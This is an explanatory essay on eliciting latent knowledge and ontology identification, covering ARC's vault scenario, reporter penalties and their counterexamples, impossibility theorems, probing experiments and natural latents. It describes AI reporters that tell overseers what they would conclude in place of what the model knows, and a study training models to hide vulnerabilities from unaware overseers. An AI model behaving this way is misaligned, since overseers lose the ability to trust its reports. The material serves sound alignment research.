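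This function is simple, but less so than it looks. A robber's pack moves, unlike a vault, so the translator has to find the pack before it can tell whether the diamond is inside. If the predictor's variables recorded atoms at each position rather than objects, the translator would also need a definition of "diamond", which brings back the question of what counts as carbon.

The reporter they fear is the human simulator. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person would conclude from seeing them. It runs the owner's calculation and answers that the diamond is in the vault with 99.99% probability, whatever the predictor's other variables imply. The two reporters agree whenever the evidence isn't misleading:

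| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | "In the vault" | "In the vault" |
| A clumsy theft | A thief leaving with the diamond | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A theft behind a fake picture | The diamond | "Stolen" | "In the vault" |

People can give reliable training answers only in cases like those in the top two rows, so good scores there don't show which reporter the developers trained. Penalties on the reporter's size or computing time might favour the direct translator, but Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to each penalty they tried.

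In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", Christiano, Cotra and Xu admit that they have no precise account of the functions that the direct translator should compute, or of why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's Bayes net and the human's both predict well because both correspond to the same reality. A direct translation would then go from the predictor's variables to reality and from there to the human's variables. This is close to causal theories of reference and has a similar weakness. It works well for the location of a diamond but not for a concept that has split into several. Later work on natural latents gives conditions under which a translation must exist.

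### Clear questions and borderline ones

Christiano and colleagues designed the vault scenario to avoid borderline cases. They count an answer as a failure only if the question has a clear meaning, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows better. They call getting answers to such questions narrow elicitation, and they expect even this to be hard.

Christiano and colleagues discuss an example that resembles phlogiston. Suppose an AI represents viruses, while its overseers believe that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If a virus infected them, the AI should intuitively say that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern of illness that people explain by miasma. If someone poisoned them instead, it should say that there was no miasma, even though the overseers would see the same pattern and conclude that there was. This resembles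 translating "rich in phlogiston" as "electropositive", since both translations keep the part of the old term that made its predictions succeed. But they wouldn't use miasma to argue that a training method fails, because the human concept is too poor to support clear verdicts.

Another example is an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects. Someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" It should say yes if nobody has touched the chair. If somebody has swapped in an identical one, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The AI can avoid this mistake without settling what makes a chair the same chair over time, as long as it gives the right kind of explanation for why the chair looks the same.

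Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, because people who can tell that they are safe and free to think can leave the harder questions to their future selves. That is a reasonable hope about catastrophes, but it doesn't help with everyday borderline cases. They describe Armstrong's model splintering as "the other half" of ontology identification and set it aside. Carbon-14 and the dead bacteria belong to that half, whereas with the stolen diamond the right answer is clear and the difficulty is getting the AI to give it.

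### A special case of eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge is the general problem of training an AI to report what it knows, regardless of how training has shaped its internal workings. Ontology identification is the special case in which the AI predicts by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, so the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. A real AI could be harder to interpret because it might learn new things while it runs or search for ways to achieve its own goals. Reporting what it knows might then require interpreting a further model that the AI had built for itself.

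When ARC announced the report, it described the mapping between an AI's model and a human's as the core difficulty discussed in it. But in the report, Christiano and colleagues were very uncertain whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge, because they didn't yet know how hard the other cases would be. They also doubted that researchers could safely assume one part was solved while working on another, since important difficulties might fall between the two.

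Researchers were still setting the mismatch aside in 2026. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an answer y to a question about a variable Y as honest if no other value of Y is more probable in the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. This definition makes sense only if the agent's model contains Y, so they assume that the model has the same variables as the environment and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge this limitation and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that "does not map to anything in your world model".

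A function f that translates the agent's variables b into the human variable would extend the definition of an honest answer, which becomes the most probable value of f(b) under the agent's beliefs. For a concept such as contamination, which splits into several in the agent's ontology, the answer would depend on f, and the agent's beliefs can't determine which f to use.

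## Why correct answers in training do not settle the translation

Two translations of a model's concepts can agree on every question people can check and disagree on the rest. Both would earn the same rewards under the obvious training method, in which people ask a reporter questions whose answers they can check, reward correct answers, and hope it will translate just as faithfully when they can't check.

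### Four tubes

Suppose the laboratory's new model predicts what its culture plates will show. Three of the model's internal variables take the values 0 or 1: m is 1 when the tube contains live mould, k is 1 when it contains a preservative that stops mould from growing on a plate, and p is 1 when the plate shows colonies. The staff label tubes by looking at the plates.

| Tube | m | k | p | Staff's label | Reporter that reads m | Reporter that reads p |
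|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile | 0 | 0 | 0 | clean | clean | clean |
| Mouldy | 1 | 0 | 1 | contaminated | contaminated | contaminated |
| Sterile, with preservative | 0 | 1 | 0 | clean | clean | clean |
| Mouldy, with preservative | 1 | 1 | 0 | none | contaminated | clean |

The reporter that reads m is a direct translator. The reporter that reads p is in effect a human simulator, because it gives the answer a person would reach from the plate. Both reporters' answers match all three labels. Anyone who knew about the live mould in the tube with preservative would call that tube contaminated, so it isn't a borderline case like the dead bacteria.

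Suppose a reporter computes the score w₁m + w₂k + w₃p, where 1 means contaminated and 0 means clean. Scoring the mouldy tube correctly requires w₁ + w₃ = 1, and scoring the sterile tube with preservative correctly requires w₂ = 0. Any value of w₁ meets these conditions if w₃ = 1 − w₁. The score of the unlabelled tube is w₁, so it can be any number. More labels of the same kind would not determine it, as in Armstrong's splintering example.

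Asking the staff to label the remaining tube could make things worse. They would look at the plate and write "clean", which forces t = 0 and so selects the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about any mistake in the labels, since a human simulator, unlike a direct translator, copies mistakes.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation where it fails. One plausible failure is enough to reject the proposal, because they want a method that works whatever the training produces.

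Some proposals improve the labels. For example, a technician could secretly add preservative to a mouldy tube and label it "contaminated", and a reporter that relied on the plate would get it wrong. But a reporter could still pass by simulating a more careful person who checks for every trick a technician might think of. That reporter would fail only when the model predicts an effect that no technician knows about.

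AI assistants might teach people about those effects. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, may acquire knowledge much more efficiently than any process that also explains it. For instance, a more powerful AlphaFold might be far easier to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds the way it does.

People could also skip the explanations and adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. This proposal faces the problem of ontology shift, because the best model may have no variables for familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. People who adopted such a model could then label only the observations themselves.

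### Penalties on the reporter

The other approach is to train the reporter to minimise the sum of its errors and a penalty that depends on how it computes its answers. If both reporters make no errors, training should produce the one with the lower penalty.

A penalty on complexity could select the direct translator for several generations and then start to select the human simulator, with no change in the scores on checkable questions. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, whereas a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The human model has a fixed size, but the definitions can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking how many people are in a room. The translation gets longer as the predictor goes from modelling solid bodies to modelling molecules, atoms and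 then fields, and eventually it could be more complex than a simulated human.

A penalty on computing time is more likely to favor a direct translator over a human simulator. To answer even a simple question, the simulator has to work out what a person would infer, while the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. Looking up results might still take a lot of computation in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, but a bigger predictor also does more of the inference in advance, so the translator's advantage could grow too. The penalty can fail if the training questions need only easy inference, because the simulator then needs little computation. Adding extremely hard questions may not help, because neither reporter can handle something like an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would make the penalty work.

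*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters that depend on variables the predictor computes late. The predicted video comes last, and a human simulator needs it. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen tears some time after the theft. A direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked it out, but a human simulator has to wait to see whether the screen tears. The penalty can fail if the thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor may then work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the theft happens. A reporter under pressure to answer early can learn to rely on what people will believe and answer "safe".

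Another penalty applies when the reporter's answers are inconsistent across many inputs, since a simulator that judges each video separately might report tampering in one and miss it in a nearly identical one. But a bad reporter could also learn to be consistent. Christiano and colleagues argue that this would be easy, though they describe their argument as far from watertight.

They then opened the problem to others in a contest that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The organisers group the main families of proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. One family penalises answers that change a lot when the world changes only a little. For example, there could be a series of thefts in which the fake screen goes up faster each time, until it fits between two frames of the video. The direct translator's answers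 barely change from one theft to the next, whereas the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". But a predictor might store the world as a list of sentences, in which case adding the word "not" would be a tiny change to its state and a huge change in the world. Whether the penalty works therefore depends on how the predictor encodes the world, which can change with every successor.

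### Reporters that work on every model

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If a developer installs a predictor that stores something else there, the answers become gibberish. A human simulator reads only the predicted video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with, where "works well" means roughly that its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predictions.

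A bad reporter can escape this penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when paired with any other. This is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, such as a simulation of a huge number of atoms that follow a few physical laws. Some contestants proposed also penalising reporters that are easy to convert into ones that work with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could be so scrambled that converting it would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch.

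These counterexamples involve reporters that hide their portability. When developers replace models, they often have a simpler reason to worry. Models trained from scratch may share little except the format of their inputs and outputs, so a reporter that works unchanged on all of them may well be reading only the inputs and outputs and ignoring what each model believes. Such a reporter can still look robust to developers, who would like to build an honesty check once and run it on every model.

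How strongly portability suggests that a reporter is a human simulator depends on how similar the models are. Suppose a reporter is equally likely to be a human simulator or a direct translator. A simulator carries over to a new model 95% of the time, and a translator carries over to an unrelated model 30% of the time. A reporter that carries over to an unrelated model then has a 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 0.76 probability of being a simulator. If the successor is a fine-tuned version of the old model, and a translator would carry over 90% of the time, the probability is only 0.51. Portability would also be weaker evidence if separately trained models turned out to have similar internal representations. A reporter that fails to carry over isn't necessarily a translator, because a simulator can also break if the new model stores its predicted video somewhere else.

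### Almost any answers can come out true

Logic suggests that the right translation has many rivals besides a simulated person. We can treat the staff's labels, such as "Tube 14 is contaminated", as sentences, and a translation as an interpretation that assigns each word something inside the network. "Contaminated" might refer to a set of internal states, in which case the sentence is true if the network's state for tube 14 belongs to that set. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation. A large network has so many states that someone could probably find an interpretation inside it for almost any set of labels.

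Three on/off variables have eight possible states. The table's labels fix the answer for three of them and leave five free, so 2⁵ = 32 rules agree with every label. With 20 on/off variables there are 1,048,576 states, and 200 labelled samples in different states leave 2 to the power of 1,048,376 rules. A cautious reporter could answer only where all the remaining rules agree, but for any unlabelled state half of them give "clean" and half give "contaminated". It would never answer for an unlabelled state unless someone first restricted the allowed rules, and that restriction would then determine the answers.

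Even a simple linear probe can fit its training answers in many ways. If a model has 4,096 activations at some layer, fitting a probe to 200 samples means solving 200 equations with 4,096 unknowns. As long as no sample's activations are a weighted sum of the others', a solution exists for any labels, including labels chosen by coin flips. A probe trained on coin flips would do no better than chance on samples kept aside for testing, but that test would not catch a rule that goes wrong only on kinds of sample missing from the archive.

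Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument applies a similar idea to language in general. Suppose there are three tubes, A, B and C, and only A is mouldy. If the name "A" instead refers to tube B, "B" to tube C and "C" to tube A, and "mouldy" applies only to tube B, then "A is mouldy" is still true, and "B is mouldy" and "C is mouldy" are still false. The same kind of reassignment works for any collection of things and words, so Putnam argued that even a theory that fits every observation doesn't determine what its words refer to.

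One reply is that causal links between words and things determine reference. Putnam answered that a theory of causal links is just more theory, whose words can also be reinterpreted. Many philosophers object that the reply appeals to the links themselves, not to sentences about them. David Lewis argued that some things are also more natural candidates for reference than others, which rules out most ways of shuffling what words refer to.

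Both replies are easier to apply to a neural network than to a human language. Researchers can change a variable and see what the network then predicts. Setting m to 1 in a sterile tube without preservative should make the model predict colonies, and a shuffled interpretation would usually get this wrong. Abram Demski won one of the ARC prizes with a similar proposal, which makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to one question, reruns the rest of the predictor's computation and then checks the reporter's other answers. A preference for simple rules also helps, because an arbitrary shuffle takes a long description. Training probably won't produce wild reinterpretations. Simple mistakes such as reading p for m are a more realistic danger. An ontology shift adds another danger, because there may be no correct interpretation to find.

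### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove that the problem with the four tubes occurs more generally. They describe the world with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the reward it receives. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides. In their main example, an AI system reads temperature, rainfall and wind measurements and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers don't observe it, so their reward can't depend on it directly, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

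A change in circumstances, such as reports from a hotter country or a jammed wind gauge, is a change in the probabilities of some variables. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it earns as much reward as possible under every such change.

An honest answer, meaning the agent's best guess, can be false because the agent has wrong information or because it has a mistaken model of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both with football referees. A referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make a wrong offside call because a linesman was wrong. Another referee has perfect linesmen but can still make a wrong call because the referee mistakenly believes they have taken bribes.

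Honesty and truthfulness coincide when the agent's observations determine the value of the variable in question and the agent is capable enough. The proof uses an earlier result by Jon Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent's model of its environment gets closer to the true one as the agent approaches robust capability. Because the observations determine the value, the true model assigns the actual value a probability of 1. Once the agent's own probability for that value is off by less than one half, the actual value is its best guess, so an honest answer is true. The theorem covers almost all environments that meet certain conditions, one of which is that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward.

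Honesty would be easy to train if developers could always reward true answers. In practice, an evaluator rewards answers that match their own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's answer in those cases, even when it believes something else. Friedl and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. A training method that selects only for optimal performance in training may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

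The proof compares two reward rules, one that rewards true answers and one that rewards answers matching the evaluator's. While the evaluator is right, both rules reward the same answers, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. An agent that always aims to match the evaluator performs perfectly throughout training, so an indifferent method may select it. When the evaluator is later wrong, the agent repeats the mistake, as the reporter that reads p does with the mouldy tube that contains preservative.

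The theorem doesn't estimate how often this would happen. It could be rare if neural network training tends to favour honest agents. But the theorem means that perfect feedback alone can't guarantee honesty.

Assuming that the agent and its developers share the same variables makes the developers' problem easier, because there is then always an honest answer for correct feedback to reward, at least on the training questions. After an ontology shift, a question may have a true answer but no honest one, and the theorem that honesty and truthfulness coincide would no longer apply.

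### When easy cases do settle the hard ones

The theorem applies only to training methods that judge an agent by its behaviour. A method that reads the network's internals can distinguish a reporter that uses m from one that uses p, and Friedl and colleagues suggest giving feedback based on such methods. But the ARC penalties also read internals, and each has a counterexample, so access to the internals doesn't solve the problem by itself. However, these counterexamples show only that some possible network defeats each penalty. A developer can check which variables the reporter uses in the actual network.

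*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to vary the quality of oversight during training and tell the model how good that oversight is. In deployment, developers would ask the model for the answers an ideal evaluator would reward. The laboratory could train on labels both from plates and from genetic tests, then ask for the result a perfect test would give. This could work if the model correctly extrapolates the difference between weak and strong oversight. But nobody can supply training examples from the ideal evaluator, so the extrapolation is ambiguous in the same way.

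More encouragingly, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a condition under which people's feedback on some cases determines what they would want in all cases. The theory is about inferring human values, but the algebra also applies to translation. Each situation has a list of feature strengths, and a person judging it has a list of believed strengths, which may be wrong. The person's score is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by how much they value that feature. If we know the beliefs and the scores, we can try to solve for the values, and the answer is unambiguous if the true list for every possible situation is a weighted sum of the believed lists.

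In one of their examples, a person scores pieces of code on four features: vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. The person believes that four pieces have the feature lists (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 3, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The fourth piece contains a vulnerability, but the person missed it. Every believed list has a zero for vulnerability, so the scores are compatible with the person hating vulnerabilities or liking them. If we add a piece in which the person notices the vulnerability, with the list (1, 0, 0, 1), then subtracting the score for (0, 0, 0, 1) from this piece's score gives the value the person places on a vulnerability. This works even though the person is still wrong about the fourth piece, as long as we know what they believed about it.

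The same method settles the case of the four tubes. Suppose a technician touches a plate with a dirty glove, so colonies grow on it although the tube is sterile. The technician knows what happened and labels the tube "clean". The tube's variables are (0, 0, 1), which forces w₃ = 0 and therefore t = 1. The mouldy tube with preservative now scores 1, "contaminated", although nobody labelled a tube of that kind. Correct answers can therefore settle the translation if they include cases where the evidence is misleading and somebody knows the truth. The calculation assumes that the reporter's rule is a weighted sum. If the reporter may use any rule, the answer for the unlabelled tube is undetermined again.

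Lang and Forré also state when an AI system's features can stand in for a person's. They define a linear ontology translation as a linear map, Ψ, that turns the AI system's feature list for every situation into the person's:

Ψ(AI system's features) = person's features

Suppose Ψ also turns the system's list of what the person believes about each observation into the person's actual beliefs. Then the system's features can represent everything the person's features can. If the feedback is unambiguous in terms of the system's features, it determines the person's values without anyone having to write down the person's concepts. So a successor doesn't need human concepts, as long as people can recover them as weighted sums of its own. This doesn't help with the dead bacteria, because the person's feature list has no settled value for "contaminated" there.

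Lang and Forré admit that we can't model human beliefs precisely. Their preliminary proposal is that large AI models could supply a good enough substitute.

### Experiments with easy and hard questions

The theory leaves open which translation training will tend to find, so researchers have studied the question experimentally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It then trained probes on the models' activations to test whether the activations still encoded the correct answer. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

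The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. For example, if a model scored 0.9 in truthful contexts and 0.5 with "Bob" in the prompt, recovering 75% of the gap would mean a score of 0.8. This is decent evidence that simple probes can detect what a model knows and not just what it outputs. However, the researchers had trained the model to make errors in response to a single keyword, which may have left its original knowledge unusually intact. The hard questions were also harder versions of the easy ones, so what counted as a correct answer stayed the same.

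*H-Probes* (2026) describes probes that reconstruct a tree structure from a model's activations, including the depth of each point and the distance between pairs of points. Probes trained on trees of depth 1–2 still worked on trees of depth 3–4, and they were more accurate on examples the model got exactly right. This is to be expected if a probe can recover only what the model has worked out. It also makes tests on hard questions harder to interpret, because a low score could mean either that the translation has failed or that the model doesn't know the answer.

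A reporter can also miss information that is there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, much like the reporter in the vault scenario. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for particular concepts. To check whether the information was there, the researchers trained simple probes to identify which of five concepts a model was hiding, a task where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They trained each probe under one of 16 combinations of fine-tuning and prompting conditions and tested it under the others. They concluded that the hidden concept left a trace that carried over between many of these conditions, so a better reader could find at least some of the information.

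Models that withhold answers strategically are a harder test. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide software vulnerabilities when the overseer seems unaware of them and to cooperate otherwise. This is closer to the situation ARC worried about than errors triggered by a name.

Generalizing to harder questions of the same kind may be easier than generalizing to a new representation. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tests both in language models. When the representation stayed the same, training only on easy problems improved performance on hard ones for every method except ordinary fine-tuning. Applying a learned procedure to a different representation was harder, though a two-stage training curriculum produced significant transfer. These experiments tested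 what the models themselves could learn, and a probe might behave differently. Still, an ontology shift is closer to a change of representation than to an increase in difficulty, so probes' success on harder questions is only weak evidence that they would still work after such a shift.

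## When translation between two models is guaranteed

Training on checkable answers can produce the wrong translation, and after an ontology shift there may be no right one. Separately trained networks seem to develop similar concepts to some extent, but this does not guarantee that a concept in one has a counterpart in another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that concepts of a particular kind must have a counterpart in any model that makes the same predictions and fully explains them.

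They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each built a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models give the same probability to every combination of two observations, X₁ and X₂, which could be two test results for one sample. The models may disagree about everything else, and they may explain X₁ and X₂ with different latents, A for Alice and B for Bob. Alice wants to be sure that A is a function of B, so that anyone who knew the value of B could work out A. She doesn't know what B is, so the guarantee has to hold for any latent Bob might use to explain the observations. In the laboratory, the staff are in Alice's position and the successor is in Bob's.

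### Mediation and redundancy

In an example from *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, someone draws random green and purple lines and sends a friend a copy of only the green ones. The friend then adds new purple lines at random. The two pictures have only the green lines in common, and these lines satisfy two conditions.

A latent L mediates between two observations if they are independent once we know L:

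P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

If you already know the green lines, studying one picture won't help you guess the purple lines in the other. Similarly, a run of sixes makes another six more likely because it suggests that the die is loaded, but it won't change your forecast if you already know the die's bias.

A latent is redundant over the two observations if either one alone is enough to work it out:

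L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Either picture shows the green lines. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bike, in which any small patch of the frame shows the bike's colour.

A variable can easily satisfy one condition without the other. The whole first picture mediates, but you can't work it out from the second picture. A constant, such as the number 42, is redundant because you can work it out from anything, but it explains none of what the observations share. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it contains everything the observations share and nothing else.

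Temperature is an example from physics. Suppose we divide a sealed container of gas at equilibrium into small chunks that each hold many molecules. Measuring any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature of them all, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates between chunks. Molecular collisions are chaotic, so once we know the temperature, knowing the exact motions in one chunk barely helps us predict those in a distant one. Both conditions hold to a very close approximation.

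### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of two observations, and that Alice's latent A and Bob's latent B each mediate between those observations. Wentworth and Lorell prove that A is guaranteed to be a function of B if and only if A is a natural latent.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose we fix the value of B. Since B mediates, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But both quantities equal A, so they always agree. If A could still be either 0 or 1, independence would mean that f₁(X₁) was sometimes 0 while f₂(X₂) was 1, which never happens. So once we fix B, A has only one possible value. Wentworth and Lorell describe this in terms of information, saying that whatever the two observations share has to pass through B.

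The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which satisfies the conditions because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. If A is a function of every latent Bob could use, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally well use X₂, so A must also be a function of X₂, which makes A redundant.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents* points out that this half of the theorem must assume that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise it could be the constant 42, which is a function of anything. The half that matters to the laboratory assumes less. If "contaminated" is redundant over two tests, and the successor's variables mediate between them, the staff's concept is a function of the successor's variables. The successor's beliefs then determine which answer about contamination is honest, even if the successor has no variable for contamination.

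Wentworth and Lorell's result resembles Schurz's correspondence theorem, which also starts from a property that shows up in two different tests. Their version allows for chance and still works when the conditions hold only approximately.

### A coin and its median

Wentworth and Lorell measure the approximation in bits. If a quantity can take several values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, our uncertainty about it is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over those values. A fair coin flip carries 1 bit of uncertainty, a yes/no question that we are 90% sure about carries 0.47, and a settled question carries none. The redundancy error of a latent is the average uncertainty about it that remains after we see one of the observations. The mediation error is the amount, in bits, that the observations still tell us about each other once we know the latent. If A has a redundancy error of at most ε_red for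 each observation, and B has a mediation error of ε_med, then

uncertainty about A, given B ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red

In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is 0. The median is only approximately redundant, because the two batches can have different medians if the coin is nearly fair.

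Carol can read the first median directly from the first batch. If she sees only the second batch, her remaining uncertainty about the first median averages 0.058 bits. One can check this roughly by hand. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which is true of about 6% of the possible biases. In those cases the median is close to a toss-up, with about 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

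The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful proof, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise, lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. A direct calculation puts the uncertainty at about 0.04 bits.

An average uncertainty of 0.12 bits about a yes/no question could mean complete certainty 88% of the time and a toss-up the other 12%. The best guess would then be wrong 6% of the time, the highest error rate possible at that average. It could also mean being about 98.4% sure every time, with the best guess wrong 1.6% of the time. The average doesn't show which situations the errors occur in.

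Translation works only from the bias to the median. The bias almost always determines the median, but a coin that lands heads 55% of the time usually gives the same median as one that lands heads 95% of the time. The median is therefore not a natural latent, since it leaves most of the similarity between the batches unexplained.

### Two tests for contamination

Suppose half of the laboratory's samples contain live mould and the rest are sterile. The staff run two assays that detect mould in unrelated ways. Each is wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. Contamination then fully explains why the two assays tend to agree, and either assay's result leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about contamination. If a successor model agrees with the staff about the assay results, and its variables also fully explain why the assays tend to agree, then those variables must determine contamination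 with at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty.

A successor that works only from handling records can't meet these conditions. Two tubes with identical records can differ in whether they contain mould, and both assays would detect the difference, so the records don't explain why the assays agree. A model that explains the agreement can't have dropped the concept of mould altogether, although the concept may be hard to find.

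The guarantee weakens quickly as the assays get worse. If each is wrong 10% of the time, either one alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The bound is then 0.94 bits, which is almost worthless for a yes/no question. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into two large ones, which helps here. If the staff run each assay five times with independent errors, the bound falls to about 0.09 bits.

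It also matters that the assays don't share a source of error. If both use the same reagent and a bad batch makes clean samples test positive, the variable the two results share is closer to "would test positive" than to contamination. A successor could fully explain the results with that variable, and the staff could easily mistake it for contamination.

The bound can be small and still leave open whether a sample containing only dead bacteria counts as contaminated. Suppose the 200 archived samples consist of 100 sterile ones, 96 with live cells and 4 with only dead bacteria. The staff use a culture plate, which detects live cells, and a genetic test, which detects foreign DNA. Both tests are error-free. "Contains foreign DNA" mediates exactly between the tests. The genetic test determines it, and the plate leaves 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it. "Contains live cells" also mediates exactly,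 but here the plate determines it and the genetic test leaves 0.12 bits of uncertainty. Both readings of "contaminated" are therefore approximate natural latents, and the theorem correctly implies that each one nearly determines the other. They disagree only about the four samples with dead bacteria, which have little effect on an error averaged over 200 samples.

If the laboratory started to receive many disinfected samples, so that a third of all samples were sterile, a third held live cells and a third held only dead ones, the 0.12 bits would rise to 0.67, and neither reading of "contaminated" would be close to a natural latent. Whether "contaminated" is a natural latent therefore depends on the mix of samples as well as on the meaning of the word.

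### When the successor predicts better

The theorem assumes that the two models make the same predictions about the observations, but developers usually replace a model because the new one predicts better. For example, the laboratory's old model may predict that the plate and the genetic test will always agree, whereas the new model correctly predicts that they will give different results for dead bacteria. The staff can apply the theorem to other observations, on which the models' predictions match, but the old concept is most likely to fail where the predictions have improved.

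The theorems in *Natural Latents* don't always hold when two models agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* had already given a counterexample when one of the paper's authors explained this to a commenter. The commenter had noted that if approximate agreement were enough, even a superintelligence would have to share approximate versions of our concepts in any area where it didn't predict much better than we do.

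In the counterexample, a device receives a million bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but she allows a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁰ (about one in a million billion) that it is unrelated noise. Bob is almost certain that it is noise and allows the same tiny chance that it is a copy. For Alice, the million-bit message is a natural latent to a very good approximation. For Bob, the natural latent is empty, because the input and output have almost nothing in common. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, but their latents differ by a million bits.

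Several commenters doubted that this is a flaw, because fifty bits of evidence can be decisive and a single run of the device would settle the matter. One compared the evidence to a short paper reporting a clever experiment, which can change how a whole field thinks about the brain. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each possibility, rather than blending them, and then try to find out which was right. These seem like fair points about how concepts ought to change, and the weighings that counted against phlogiston didn't take many bits to write down either. But they do little to guarantee translation to the next model.

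One repair Wentworth and Lorell suggested is to choose the latent more carefully. They describe a natural latent for each agent that occasionally contains random noise or the message, and with these Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies. This idea gives a general bound, which they call mediocre because it gets worse as the number of observations grows. Another repair replaces probabilities with the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) uses it to explain how two minds that compress data as much as possible could arrive at roughly the same categories.

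### When there is no natural latent

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) describes a fair bit and a copy that is replaced by a fresh random bit 1% of the time. The two still share 0.955 bits of information. But only a constant can be computed from each bit separately with results that always match, because every combination of values is possible. Since 0 can occur with 1, any rule that always gives matching results must give the same result for both values.

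Explaining why two observations agree can also take more information than they share. If two assays disagree on 10% of samples, they share 0.531 bits, but the simplest variable that fully accounts for their agreement contains 0.873 bits of information about them. A concept that fully explains the agreement therefore includes information that neither assay reveals alone.

A follow-up, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), calculates this shortfall for measurements that follow a bell curve. Suppose two gauges estimate the amount of mould in a tube. If a concept fully explains why the gauges agree, then after you read one gauge, reading the other can still give you up to half a bit more information about the concept. Surprisingly, the shortfall approaches half a bit as the gauges become more alike, and falls to zero only when they are identical. This is because a second gauge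 doubles the data, which halves the variance of your estimate. Halving the variance adds ½ × log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information, however much data you started with. The shortfall drops sharply if you accept a concept that leaves a little of the agreement unexplained.

The post concludes that an AI's version of any concept it shares with us will contain something we can't recover from our own view, and vice versa. This may matter less than it sounds, because half a bit only slightly blurs an exact amount of mould, and a coarser concept such as "more than a trace" might be little affected. *Introduction*, the first post in the series, also acknowledges that the real world isn't even approximately made of bell curves, although a calculation with a biased die gives the same half bit.

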